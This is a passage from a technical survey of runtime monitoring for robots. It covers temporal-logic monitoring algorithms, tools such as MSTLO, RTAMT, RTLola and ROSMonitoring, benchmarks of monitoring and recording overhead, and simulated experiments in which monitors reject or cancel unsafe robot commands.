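An "always" operator with a time window needs the minimum of the last so many values, over and over. At ten samples a second, a 60 s window contains 601 values, and comparing them all at every sample would be wasteful. Deshmukh and colleagues use a method known as Lemire's algorithm, which keeps a short list of candidates. It has two rules:

- When a new value arrives, discard every value in the list that is greater than or equal to it. Those values are older, so they will leave the window first, and they can never be the minimum again.
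- When the value at the front of the list is too old for the window, discard it.

The front of the list is then always the minimum. On the margins from the first table, with a window of three samples, the list develops like this:

| New margin | Values discarded | List afterward | Minimum of the last three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | none | 4 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 5 | none | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
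| 3 | none | 1, 3 | 1 |

The 5 stays in the list at the third step, although 2 is smaller, because the 5 will still be in the window after the 2 has left. The last column matches the results for □[0,2] p in the offline table. If the next two margins were 6 and 7, the list would become 1, 3, 6 and then, after the 1 expired, 3, 6, 7, with a minimum of 3. "Eventually" works the same way with the comparison reversed.

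Each value enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so n samples cause at most 2n changes to the list, however long the window is. The time per sample is therefore constant when averaged over the run, or *amortized*, but a single sample can take much longer. If a robot has been moving steadily away from people for a minute, the margins have been rising and the list contains the whole window. When someone then steps out from behind a shelf, one low reading clears all 601 entries. An engineer with a hard limit on computing time per sample should plan for that case, not the average.

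### Where the cost rises

"Until" doesn't fit this scheme because it combines a maximum over one signal with a minimum over another, and the minimum covers a different stretch of time for each candidate moment. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring library in which "always" and "eventually" take constant time per sample, while the time for "until" grows linearly with its upper time bound. That growth comes from how the library works and isn't inherent to "until". Deshmukh and colleagues rewrote "until" in terms of simpler operators in their own tool.

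Robust satisfaction intervals, which give the range of margins still possible for an unfinished trace, take even longer to compute. In MSTLO the time per sample becomes linear for "always" and quadratic for "until". Thomsen and colleagues explain that intervals often overlap, so the monitor can discard fewer of them. For example, the minimum of [1, 4] and [2, 3] is [1, 3], and the monitor must keep both intervals because each supplies one end of the result. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping separate lists for the lower and upper ends. Evaluating the formula for every moment of the run adds more work, since one new sample can narrow the intervals for all the start times that are still open.

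The type of output also affects how much memory a monitor needs. Thomsen and colleagues counted the values their library had to keep for a rule with a 1,000 s window around a 100 s deadline, sampled once a second. The peak was 4 values for true-or-false verdicts, 686 for ordinary robustness and 1,202 for intervals. True-or-false verdicts needed only 4 because each of the formula's two time operators keeps a list of candidates, and a list of true-or-false candidates can't have more than two entries. An "until" over 1,000 s needed 2,002 values for every type of output.

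### Formulas about the past

Engineers can avoid the wait for a verdict by writing the specification about the past. The usual counterpart of "until" is "since": φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some earlier moment and φ has held from then on. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, update it with one stored number:

new value = max(ψ now, min(φ now, old value))

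This is the backward procedure for "until" with time reversed. Everything the formula refers to has already happened, so the monitor has an exact value at every sample.

Dokhanchi and colleagues show the difference on a simulated car engine whose air-fuel ratio may leave its permitted range only briefly. The future-time version of the rule requires that whenever the ratio is out of bounds, it returns within a second and then stays in bounds for a second. The past-time version requires that whenever the ratio is out of bounds, it was in bounds for one full second within the last two. Apart from the first and last 2 s, the same traces satisfy both versions. But their monitor has to output a number immediately, and without a forecast it treats the future-time rule as requiring only that the ratio be in bounds now. The monitor reported a false violation of the future-time rule at about 4 s, but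 not of the past-time rule.

A monitor that could return "not yet known" would also have avoided the false alarm, but Dokhanchi and colleagues reject that option because a supervisor can't act on such a verdict. Still, the past-time version doesn't detect violations any sooner. "No request has been open for more than 60 s" becomes false just after the 60 s mark, which is also the earliest that a monitor of the original delivery rule can establish a violation.

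*RTAMT* (Ničković and Yamaguchi, 2020) presents a monitoring library that automates the rewriting and also connects to ROS. The procedure, called *pastification*, delays the whole evaluation by the horizon and replaces each future operator with a past one. For example, the inner part of the stopping rule, ◇[2,10] □[0,5] still, has a horizon of 15 s. Its past version is true if, at some moment in the last 8 s, the robot had been still for the preceding 5 s. The result applies to a stop command given 15 s ago.

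The delay is harmless for a simple rule such as □[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5). The monitor always reports on a window that began 10 s ago, but that window includes the newest reading, so the monitor reports a reading of 0.4 m at once. The delay causes problems when an engineer joins rules with different horizons. In "d ≥ 0.5, and a delivery follows within 60 s of a request", the postponed formula pairs each delivery verdict with the distance from 60 s earlier, so the monitor would report a near-collision a minute late. With this kind of monitor, the warehouse's two requirements are better written as two separate formulas.

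RTAMT's discrete-time monitors run at a constant rate, which also limits the memory and other resources they use. Its dense-time monitors process events whenever they arrive and have no such limit, because any number of events can fall within one window.

### Rules without a deadline

An operator with no time limit has an infinite horizon, so under the buffering rule a monitor would have to store the whole trace. For several common patterns, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the monitor can replace the old part of the trace with one or two numbers. For □ (d ≥ 0.5), it keeps the lowest margin so far. For □ (request → ◇[0,60] delivered), it keeps one number for all the moments it has already decided and a queue for the last 60 s. The queue has a fixed maximum length if the engineer knows the shortest possible time between samples. At one sample per second, that maximum is 60 entries.

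A monitor needs to store only one number even for "every request is eventually granted", a property on which no monitor can reach a final verdict. The number records whether a request is open. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, an ungranted request sets the number to −1, a grant sets it to +1, and nothing else changes it. For "the robot docks infinitely often", the monitor needs no memory, since the result is just the latest reading. These monitors need so little memory because they follow the finite-trace convention, which treats the trace so far as the whole run. Thomsen and colleagues leave out unbounded operators for now because, they argue, the true interval for many such formulas never narrows from the full range of the sensor.

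### Monitors built from streams

A temporal logic is awkward for some things that engineers want to monitor, such as averages, counts and comparisons between sensors. RTLola is a specification language that treats the trace as a set of *input streams* and lets the engineer define *output streams* computed from them, much like columns in a spreadsheet. A *trigger* is a condition that raises an alarm. A specification for the warehouse might read:

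```
input d: Float32
output streak := if d >= 0.5 then 0 else streak.offset(by: -1, or: 0) + 1
trigger streak > 3 "Too close to a person"
```

The second line counts consecutive readings below 0.5 m. The *offset* expression fetches the stream's own previous value, or 0 if there isn't one. The alarm goes off at the fourth low reading in a row, so a single glitch in the scanner doesn't stop the robot.

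Before the monitor runs, RTLola's tools build a dependency graph of the streams. An arrow runs from each stream to every stream it reads, labelled with the number of steps back it reads. For example, *streak* reads the current value of d and its own value from one step back. Schirmer explains that the tools use this graph to work out the order of evaluation and to plan memory. They also use it to reject invalid definitions, such as "a := a", which is true for any value of a, and "a := not a", which is true for none.

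Sensors rarely report at the same moment, so an output that combines two inputs needs a rule for when to update. It can update only when both inputs have new values, or it can use the last known value of whichever is missing. Outputs can also run on a clock, for example once a second. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, give the example of an average height over the past two minutes, computed once a second. The monitor can compute this average from a count and a sum for each of the last 120 seconds instead of storing every reading, so memory stays fixed even if the altimeter sends data faster than expected. A median can't be computed from such partial results.

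Baumeister and colleagues want to know these limits before takeoff because a monitor that runs out of memory in flight could disturb the aircraft it is supposed to protect. This restricts what the engineer can write in the specification. The delivery rule, for example, needs RTLola's templates when several orders are open. The number of template copies depends on events during the run, so the engineer can't determine the memory requirement from the specification unless something else limits the number of open orders. The version of RTLola that Baumeister and colleagues used omits templates for efficiency.

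### Putting the monitor on a chip

The same team translates RTLola specifications into a hardware description language and loads them onto an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits engineers can define after manufacture. The monitor then shares neither processor time nor memory with the flight software, and it evaluates independent streams in parallel. For example, a monitor for a twelve-sided area boundary checks all twelve sides at once.

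The design software also reports whether the chip has enough room and how much power the monitor will draw. Baumeister and colleagues built three monitors for an unmanned helicopter. They checked the helicopter's sensors individually, its sensors against each other, and its position against the boundary. Each monitor needed less than 600 bytes of memory and drew at most 2.1 W.

The chip evaluates clock-driven triggers on schedule, but in this design it cannot report the result until the next event arrives. The delay is short on an aircraft where many sensors feed one line. If the whole line failed, the chip would never report the alarm about missing data.

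Changing the specification on an FPGA requires generating a new circuit and rewriting thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of the chip's small lookup tables. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed circuit that accepts a new formula as data, much as a processor accepts a new program. The circuit consists of identical processing elements, queues, and switches that connect them in the shape of the formula's tree.

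Each queue has a cell for every recent time step, containing true, false or "maybe". For "eventually, 1 to 3 steps from now, granted", the element follows two rules:

- If *granted* is true now, the cells for 1, 2 and 3 steps ago change from "maybe" to true.
- If *granted* is false now, the cell for 3 steps ago changes from "maybe" to false, because its last chance has gone.

"Always" follows the same rules with true and false swapped, and "until" uses two or three elements that share a queue. To switch formulas, the operator sends new settings through the chip's ordinary input pins. In a simulation of a small version, switching took 41 clock cycles. The monitor then gave one verdict per cycle, each 8 to 11 cycles after the moment it applied to, depending on the formula.

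The largest version of the chip handles 16 yes-or-no signals and time bounds of up to 256 steps. Hebballi and colleagues haven't manufactured it, but they estimate from the circuit design that it would take up 0.55 mm² and run at 1.25 GHz. The chip doesn't output robustness values. At full speed, 256 steps last about 0.2 microseconds, which suits checks on a processor's individual instructions. The 60 s delivery deadline would fit only if the chip sampled about every quarter of a second.

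### Cutting a mission into segments

All the methods so far work online or have a version that does, but some analyses need the entire trace. Schirmer opens the offline part of the thesis with a self-described "hot take" that offline monitoring currently matters more than online monitoring for autonomous systems. Schirmer gives no figures to support this opinion, but the two methods in that part are examples of what a finished log makes possible.

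Both use *temporal behavior trees*. Behavior trees, a popular way to program robots, divide a task into subtasks. Schirmer's version keeps this branching but puts an STL formula at each leaf. A *sequence* node requires its children to succeed one after another on consecutive pieces of the trace. A *fallback* node requires at least one child to succeed, and a *parallel* node requires a given number to succeed on the same piece. Other nodes set time limits or repeat a subtask. The trees can express some properties that STL can't, such as "p holds at every other step".

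The specification doesn't say where one piece ends and the next begins, so the monitor has to find the best place to cut. Suppose a robot must first reach a shelf (a) and then keep its arm raised (b). Over four samples, the margins are −2, 1, 3, −1 for a and −3, −1, 2, 4 for b:

| Cut after sample | Highest a before the cut | Lowest b after the cut | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
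| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The best cut is after the third sample, with a robustness of 3. *Trace segmentation* finds the best cuts for the whole tree and returns them with the margin of each piece. If a mission fails, the engineer can see which phase failed and by how much, whereas a single robustness value gives only the worst margin.

The robot has reached the shelf after the second sample, but a later cut may turn out better, so an online monitor would have to keep track of every possible cut. Schirmer leaves online monitoring of these trees as an open problem and suggests two ways to simplify it. The robot's controller could signal which subtask it is executing, or the monitor could move to the next subtask as soon as the current one succeeds, without revisiting earlier cuts.

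Even offline, the search takes a lot of time and memory. The algorithm fills in a table with an entry for each node of the tree and each possible start and end of a piece, so memory grows with the square of the trace's length and time with its cube. A trace of 25,000 samples has over 300 million start-end pairs. Schirmer uses two shortcuts. The first keeps only, for example, every 25th sample, provided that no predicate changes between true and false within a block of that size. If the thinned trace satisfies the specification, so does the original, but the thinned trace may fail even when the original satisfies it. The second shortcut stops searching once it finds a successful segmentation. It correctly determines success or failure but can understate the margin.

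Schirmer tested segmentation on eight simulated landings of a drone on a moving ship, with wind from the front or the side. Each log covered about two minutes and had between 22,046 and 25,313 entries. The specification allowed four maneuvers: approaching straight from behind, from the side, diagonally, or diagonally with the drone's nose at an angle to the ship's heading. After thinning, segmenting the slowest two logs took 28 and 29 s, and each of the others took 4 s or less.

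In the six logs that weren't oblique, the final descent was the weakest phase. Its best possible score is 1, because the specification allows a landing up to a meter from the target. Five descents scored between 0.22 and 0.49, and one straight-in landing scored −0.60, which appears to be a failure.

The algorithm matched both oblique landings to the ordinary diagonal maneuver, and both appeared to fail. When Schirmer forced an oblique interpretation on one of the logs, the fit was even worse, and the margins indicated that this was because the controller had never turned the drone far enough. A plain "violated" verdict wouldn't have revealed this cause. The failures are less certain than the successes because they come from thinned traces.

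Segmentation also works on flights by human pilots. Schirmer applied it to a study in which thirteen people each flew a simulated drone through six waypoints 25 times. Most completed the first leg, but few completed the second, probably because of an obstacle next to the waypoint. The pilots also consistently failed to finish at the required end position.

### Finding the smallest repair

*Trace repair* takes a trace that violates its specification and looks for the most similar trace that satisfies it. The repaired trace must have the same length and obey a model of the vehicle's motion, including limits on its controls. The most similar trace is usually the one with the smallest sum of differences in the vehicle's state, such as position and speed, over all samples, but it can also be the one with the fewest changed samples.

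In principle, an optimization program can solve this directly. The engineer translates the specification into yes-or-no variables, one for each part of the tree on each possible piece of the trace, and the solver searches for the best combination. The number of variables again grows with the square of the trace's length, and the solving time can grow exponentially. Schirmer offers two ways around this:

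- *Incremental repair* starts from a segmentation and changes only the pieces that failed. It first tries to leave the ends of a piece where they were, so that the neighboring pieces still fit. If that doesn't work, it lets the ends move, then includes any neighbors this affects, and only as a last resort moves up the tree.
- *Landmark-based repair* settles the either-or choices in advance. If the robot has to reach a shelf at some moment in the next 10 s, the algorithm picks the moment when it came closest and requires it to be at the shelf then. What remains is a much easier problem without yes-or-no variables. The algorithm then tries other moments and keeps the best result.

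The test case was a diagonal landing that failed in three of its four phases. The log was thinned from 25,349 entries to 1,014. The direct method ran out of memory on the full specification and took about 2,200 s on a simplified one. Incremental repair took 29.62 s on the full specification. It changed the drone's position only slightly and mostly adjusted its heading as it moved over the deck.

Schirmer then loosened the specification so that the drone could be above the touchdown point at any moment of that phase, not just at the end. This made the problem harder because the solver had more moments to choose from. Incremental repair now took 278 s. Landmark-based repair found a first solution in 12 s and a comparable one after roughly 40 s. It also repaired the full log, without thinning, in 362 s.

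How realistic a repair is depends on how accurately the model describes the robot. For the landing, Schirmer simplified the helicopter's dynamics to four independent equations, one for each of the three directions and one for the heading, so the real aircraft might not be able to fly the repaired path exactly. Because the length is fixed, the method also cannot find a repair when the only remedy is to take more time.

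The thesis also proposes repairing a planned path to correct an untrusted planner's output before the vehicle follows it. Repair is fast enough for this before takeoff, but during a two-minute landing, a 30 s repair would often come too late.

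## Benchmarks of the load that monitoring puts on a robot

Computing a verdict is only one of the costs of monitoring. The robot also has to supply the events, something has to carry or store them, and in synchronous designs the robot waits for the answer. When each cost arises depends on the mode:

| Cost | Offline | Online, asynchronous | Online, synchronous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining events | During the run | During the run | During the run |
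| Moving or storing them | To a disk during the run, often to a server later | To the monitor during the run | To the monitor during the run |
| Evaluating the formula | After recording, on any computer | During the run | During the run |
| Waiting for the verdict | None | None | At each checked event |

Most benchmarks cover only one or two of these rows, so a tool with an excellent evaluation time can still slow a robot down.

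### Evaluating the formula

Thomsen and colleagues timed their MSTLO library on a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip. The test signal was a wave between −1 and 1 that slowed from one cycle every 10 s to one every 10,000 s. They sampled it once a second, 20,000 times, and averaged 50 runs for each of three formulas:

- *Range*: x is between −0.5 and 0.5 now.
- *Response*: for the next 1,000 s, whenever x exceeds 0.5, it falls below 0 within 100 s.
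- *Until*: x stays below 0.5 until it falls below 0, which happens within 1,000 s.

They ran the same test on RTAMT, the library by Ničković and Yamaguchi. The results in microseconds per sample were:

| Library and output | Range | Response | Until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTLO, true or false, as early as possible | 0.163 | 0.268 | 1.12 |
| MSTLO, true or false, after the full horizon | 0.159 | 0.289 | 3.73 |
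| MSTLO, robustness | 0.156 | 0.287 | 4.39 |
| MSTLO, robust satisfaction interval | 0.171 | 469 | 2,730 |
| RTAMT, robustness, discrete time | 3.10 | 4.76 | 218 |
| RTAMT, robustness, dense time | 106 | 77.3 | Not supported |

On the response formula, an interval took about 1,600 times as long as a plain robustness value, because overlapping intervals are harder to discard.

The MSTLO figures above are for its Rust version. MSTLO was still about 13 times faster than RTAMT's discrete-time monitor on the first two formulas, and about 50 times faster on "until", when both were called from Python. Thomsen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to RTAMT's heavier use of Python and partly to its discrete-time monitor lacking the sliding-window shortcut. Because the gap reflects differences between the two implementations, it is little guide to how much computation online monitoring requires.

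The interval time for "until" grows with the square of the number of samples in the window, so engineers who want to apply these timings should count samples rather than seconds. The benchmark's 1,000 s window contained only about 1,000 samples, and each took 2,730 microseconds. On a robot that takes ten samples a second, the same window would contain 10,000 samples, and each would take roughly 270,000 microseconds. A new sample would arrive every 100,000 microseconds, so the monitor would fall further and further behind. With a 100 s window, which would contain about 1,000 samples, it would keep up.

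Quansah and Bonnah (2026) present *SENTIL*, a monitor that can also estimate probabilities, such as the chance of a collision in the next 10 s. They compared it with RTAMT on five ordinary STL formulas, using signals of 100,000 samples and a server with a 64-core processor. Over 100 runs, SENTIL averaged between 8.1 and 17.1 ms per signal, depending on the formula, and RTAMT averaged between 280.2 and 941.4 ms. These timings make SENTIL 35 to 63 times faster, although the paper's text gives 14 to 31 times. The timings seem more reliable because they put RTAMT at 2.8 to 9.4 microseconds per sample, close to what Thomsen and colleagues measured on their two easier formulas with a different machine.

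The difference in speed between the tools hardly matters for offline monitoring. At the slowest of those rates, RTAMT would check the 288,000 samples from an eight-hour warehouse shift in under 3 s, and SENTIL would check them in about 0.05 s.

In online monitoring, evaluation may not be the largest part of the delay. Quansah and Bonnah also connected SENTIL to a simulated car that produced sensor data 500 times a second, so SENTIL had 2 ms to process each frame. Its median time per frame was 0.64 ms, and 99% of frames took 1.83 ms or less. The average delay from a sensor measurement to the detection of a violation was 2.1 ms, including the time to send and unpack the messages. Their table of integration overhead shows that calling SENTIL from a ROS 2 program added 2.4% to the monitoring time, but their text gives a figure below 0.5%.

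### Waiting for the verdict

Paltrinieri and Ferrando benchmarked ROSMonitoring's support for ROS 2 actions and measured the time that monitoring adds apart from evaluating the formula. The checking program read each event and always replied that nothing was wrong, so the added time came from intercepting messages, converting them to text, sending them to the checking program, waiting for its reply and forwarding them.

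Each action asked a server for the first few Fibonacci numbers. The server published the growing sequence as progress reports, returned the full sequence at the end and added no artificial delay. The benchmark varied three quantities:

- the length of the sequence, from 2 to 20 numbers
- the number of client–server pairs, from 1 to 20
- the number of goals sent to each pair, from 1 to 20

This gave 7,600 conditions. Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran each condition five times with monitoring and five times without, for 76,000 executions and about 8.4 million goals. The client waited for one result before sending the next goal. Because the unmonitored runs had occasional large spikes, the comparison uses the median of each set of five.

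Monitoring slowed runs by a median factor of 6.52, and half of the conditions had factors between 5.58 and 7.74. Monitored runs were slower in every condition but one, where spikes in the unmonitored runs distorted the result. In the largest condition, 400 goals for sequences of 20 numbers took 0.877 s without monitoring and 8.766 s with it.

With a single client–server pair, the added time grew almost in proportion to the number of goals, at about 5 to 8 ms per action, so it didn't come mainly from one-time setup. Across all conditions, the median added time per action rose from 5.45 ms for 2 numbers to 16.80 ms for 20. Spreading the same goals over more pairs also made a small difference, lengthening monitored runs by 16.9% and unmonitored ones by about 8% at 20 numbers.

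These overheads are large because the monitor queries the checking program synchronously, once for every topic message and twice for every service call. If the server publishes a progress report for every new number, a goal for 20 numbers produces 18 reports, four service messages and a few status updates. That is about 25 exchanges, so each one adds less than a millisecond.

The ratio of 6.52 is high mostly because the actions were so short. In the largest condition, an unmonitored action took about 2 ms, so a delay of several milliseconds made it several times longer. Adding 16.80 ms to a 52 s delivery would lengthen it by 0.03%. For this reason, Paltrinieri and Ferrando warn against applying their ratios to longer robot actions.

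The added milliseconds don't carry over directly either. A delivery robot that reports its progress ten times a second would send 520 reports in 52 s, many more than any action in the benchmark, but it can keep driving while the monitor checks each report. Delays matter most before the robot starts moving or carries out a command. A program that had to complete 100 short actions a second would have a serious problem, because a monitored action in the largest condition took about 22 ms.

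Short runs inflate ratios in ordinary software too. In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) monitored the tests of 1,463 Python projects against 73 specifications. With the best of their four online algorithms, the median project's tests took 5.78 times as long as without monitoring, and the worst project's took 849 times as long. But the median project's tests took only 1.1 s without monitoring. Inserting the instrumentation took a median of 0.42 s by one method and 4.77 s by another, so on a run this short the choice of instrumentation method can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

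Paltrinieri and Ferrando didn't time ROSMonitoring's offline mode, so their results don't show how much of the slowdown an offline user would avoid. Logging would remove the wait for a verdict, but ROSMonitoring would still have to intercept messages and convert them to text.

### What recording costs

The argument that offline monitoring puts less load on a robot than online monitoring depends on logging taking little computation. The best evidence for this comes from tracing, which keeps short records of what the software does. In *ros2_tracing*, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) placed *tracepoints* in the code of ROS 2 itself to record when a program publishes a message, receives one or starts a calculation.

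One benchmark of tracing measured the time from publishing a message to handling it, with one publisher and one subscriber. Messages ranged from 1 to 256 KiB and were sent at rates from 100 to 2,000 a second. Each combination of size and rate ran for an hour without tracing and an hour with every tracepoint enabled. Tracing added 0.0033 ms per message on average. That is about twice what an earlier measurement of about 158 nanoseconds per tracepoint would suggest, since each message passes ten tracepoints.

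The test programs ran under favorable conditions, with the highest priority on a real-time version of Linux and power-saving features off. Bédard and colleagues caution that on a very busy robot, or one with a weak processor, the overhead might add up enough to delay messages. They suggest tracing only some programs, or using only about half of the tracepoints.

Tracing is well suited to specifications about timing. In one example, a calculation that should have started every 100 ms once started 107.8 ms after the previous one. Bédard and colleagues combined the ROS 2 trace with one from the operating system and found that the program had spent 9.9 ms waiting for a processor. However, these tracepoints don't record the distance to the nearest person, so to check the 0.5 m rule, the robot has to record the contents of its messages, which can be enormous.

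Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, give typical data rates for a robot's sensors. The last column converts their figures to storage:

| Data | Message size and rate | Network load (Mbit/s) | Storage per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion sensor | 320 bytes, 200 per second | 0.72 | 0.3 GB |
| Flat laser scan | 4.3 KB, 40 per second | 1.4 | 0.6 GB |
| One compressed camera | 150 KB, 30 per second | 36 | 16 GB |
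| Smaller LiDAR point cloud | 644 KB, 20 per second | 103 | 46 GB |
| Depth camera | 600 KB, 30 per second | 147 | 66 GB |
| Larger LiDAR point cloud | 2.72 MB, 20 per second | 435 | 196 GB |
| Driving workload with two LiDARs, four cameras and a depth camera | Mixed | 830 | 374 GB |

Recording the full driving workload for an eight-hour shift would take about 3 TB. If the robot already computes the distance d on board, recording only d over the same shift takes about 2.3 MB. The smaller log is enough to check the 0.5 m rule, but not to check whether the robot computed d correctly or whether it met a later specification that depends on other data.

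The disk's write speed also limits recording. ROS Index's *rosbag2 performance benchmarking* notes that throughput can't exceed it over a long recording, because memory can absorb the excess only for a while. If the excess continues, either the queue grows until memory runs out or the recorder drops messages, according to MCAP's *Comparison of Rosbag2 Storage Plugins*. Yu and colleagues reached this limit on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer that stores its data on an SD card. Unwritten messages piled up in memory at about 262 Mbit/s, and the recording test couldn't run at 524 Mbit/s.

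Engineers can reduce the recorder's load by postponing some of its work. ROS Index describes a "fastwrite" setting for robots with limited resources, which omits the checksums and the message index. Without an index, an analyst can't jump to a point in the file or read only selected topics, which removes a main advantage of a finished log.

Compressing a recording saves space but can delay access to the file. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an experiment that used ROS 2 recordings on a spacecraft. In ground tests, compressing a 5 GB recording to about 4 GB delayed its completion by around 10 minutes. The team switched off compression during recording and compressed the files before sending them to Earth. A warehouse that wants to check each robot's log every hour could also wait to compress the logs until after recording.

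### How observation changes the run

Recording can also change the behavior it is supposed to capture. Under ROS 2's usual communication system, DDS, a tool receives a topic by subscribing to it, and the publisher sends each subscriber a separate copy over the network. A recorder on another computer therefore doubles the traffic of a topic that had one subscriber. Yu and colleagues call this disturbance the *probe effect*.

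The benchmark streamed data from one laptop to another for 60 s at a time, ten times per condition. The second laptop ran the original subscriber, representing the robot's own software, alongside one of two observing tools. The first was the standard ROS 2 recorder, which saved every topic. The second was a standard command that measures a single topic's message rate as messages arrive, in effect a very simple online monitor.

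DDS has a best-effort setting, which sends each message once, and a reliable setting, which resends lost ones. The table shows the share of messages that the original subscriber failed to receive in the test period:

| Data and connection | No observer | Online rate check | Recorder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving workload, wired, best-effort | 0% | 38.5% | 75.5% |
| Driving workload, wired, reliable | 24.0% | 42.5% | 79.3% |
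| Larger LiDAR, wired, reliable | 0% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Smaller LiDAR, wireless, reliable | 0% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Depth camera, wireless, reliable | 1.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

The driving workload needs about 830 Mbit/s, and the wired connection can carry about 940. The recorder subscribes to every topic, and the connection can't carry this second copy of the data, so the robot's own software loses data. None of the six single-sensor streams lost data on the wired best-effort connection. The harm from monitoring therefore depends on the network's spare capacity. It also depends more on what a tool subscribes to than on when the verdict is computed. On the driving workload, the rate check did less harm than the recorder because it subscribed to only one LiDAR.

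These results apply to tools that receive data over a network. If the sensor program and the recorder run on the same computer, DDS can pass messages through shared memory, which avoids the extra network traffic. The recorder still needs processor time and disk space.

A separate copy can also make the log misleading. Yu and colleagues deliberately dropped 10% of the traffic and compared the recording with what the original subscriber received. The overall loss rates were similar, at 11.1% for the recorder and 9.2% for the subscriber, but the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the subscriber missed. This overlap rose to 22% when they dropped 20% of the traffic. If a robot drove too close to someone because its controller never received a warning from the scanner, the recording would probably contain the warning. An offline monitor would correctly report the violation, but an engineer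 reading the log might blame the controller instead of the network. An online monitor that subscribes separately has the same problem.

Their own tool, ros2probe, copies the packets already traveling to the original subscriber instead of subscribing itself, and uses a filter in the operating system to select the topics of interest. In the loss test, its recordings missed exactly the messages that the subscriber missed. It added no network traffic, and the subscriber lost no messages when ros2probe recorded the driving workload over the wired best-effort connection.

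ros2probe also used much less computing power than the standard rate command. On the Raspberry Pi, with 500 messages of 64 KiB a second, ros2probe used 3.7% of the processor's total capacity and the standard command used 26%. ros2probe can't observe data that programs exchange through shared memory. It also can't record a topic that has no subscribers, because DDS doesn't send such data over the network.

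### What the benchmarks leave out

Averages and medians describe the typical overhead, but a safety function also has to work when it is running slowest. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 cm during a 10 ms delay and 75 cm during a half-second stall, which is more than the distance it has to keep from people. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly argues that the longest 5% and 1% of message delays matter as much as the mean when safety depends on them.

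Few of the benchmarks report worst-case figures. Thomsen and colleagues give means and standard deviations, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando give medians of five runs to suppress outliers. Quansah and Bonnah give a 99th percentile for the simulated car, but at 500 frames a second, the slowest 1% is still five frames every second. Even a measured maximum would be only the worst case that occurred during the test. A guaranteed limit requires analysing the monitor's code and the computer it runs on.

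Another gap is contention for resources. On a working robot, the monitor competes with navigation, image processing and other monitors. Paltrinieri and Ferrando sent one goal at a time, although all of a monitor's exchanges share a single connection and have to take turns. With ten goals active, an urgent request could wait behind progress reports from the other nine. Their benchmark doesn't measure that wait, or separate the existing delay into communication and processing time.

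The benchmarks also largely omit energy use. Quansah and Bonnah report that a Raspberry Pi running SENTIL on a road vehicle drew less than 4 W, but that figure covers the whole computer and doesn't isolate the increase caused by monitoring. None of the recording benchmarks measured the energy used to write hundreds of gigabytes to disk or send them over a wireless network. To find the effect on a battery-powered robot, engineers would need to run the same task with and without monitoring and compare the charge left at the end.

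## Simulation experiments on detecting and preventing violations

An online monitor prevents a violation only if its verdict changes the robot's behavior in time. Engineers usually test this in simulation first, because they can repeat collisions between a robot and a person without hurting anyone.

### Rejecting and canceling commands

A monitor can intervene most easily before the robot has started. When a program requests an action, the monitor checks the request and refuses it if the action would break a requirement. In ROS 2, the monitor can't just drop the request, because the program would keep waiting for a reply. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's extension of ROSMonitoring therefore sends its own reply, with the goal marked as not accepted.

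To stop a robot that has already accepted a goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation with that goal's identifier. If a progress report reveals a violation, the monitor withholds the report and also tries to cancel the goal, because withholding the report alone would hide the problem from the program that reads it without stopping the robot. If the violation appears only in the final result, the monitor can mark the result as aborted, but the robot has already finished.

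Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried out refusals on a simulated Husky A200 wheeled base with a Kinova arm and gripper. Nav2 drives the base, and a separate package, MoveIt 2, plans the arm's movements. Neither package has complete information about the other, so the monitor enforces three properties that involve both:

- P1: Navigation may start only if the arm is in one of two compact poses, one for driving empty and one for carrying an object.
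- P2: No new arm movement may start during navigation.
- P3: The gripper may not start to open during navigation.

In the first scenario, the robot starts a five-meter drive with its arm stowed, and a program then sends a request to move the arm. Without the monitor, the arm unfolds while the base is moving. With the monitor, the request fails, the drive continues, and the arm can move after the drive ends. In the second scenario, the robot picks up a box and drives off, and after two meters a program sends a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot drops the box. With the monitor, the gripper stays closed.

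These experiments are demonstrations and don't measure a detection rate. P1 never blocked anything, because the arm was in a permitted pose at the start of both drives. The three properties also allow the arm to unfold during a drive in one case. If an arm request arrives just before a navigation request, P2 allows it because the robot isn't navigating yet, and P1 then allows the drive because the arm hasn't left its stowed pose. To prevent this, P1 would also have to require that the arm has no active goal.

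### How early a monitor has to act

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can halt at a violation and raise an error, but a vehicle can't go back in time and try something else. To keep a car at least one foot from others, a monitor therefore has to account for the car's stopping distance, which depends on its speed, as well as the current gap.

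They also prove when a fallback can restore safety. If the monitor replaces a bad command before it reaches the motors or brakes, the safety proof for the model still holds. If the fault is in the vehicle's physical behavior, such as wheel slip, the proof holds only if the fallback acts from the moment the deviation begins. A real monitor can detect the slip only from its effects, so it needs an extra safety margin.

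For the warehouse robot, suppose the speed v is 1.5 m/s and the brakes can slow it by a = 1.5 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 0.75 m to stop. During the total delay t between a change in the world and the start of braking, it travels another vt. To stay 0.5 m from a person who is standing still, it has to react at a distance of

D = 0.5 + vt + v²/(2a).

| Speed (m/s) | D with a delay of 0.1 s (m) | D with a delay of 0.5 s (m) |
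| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
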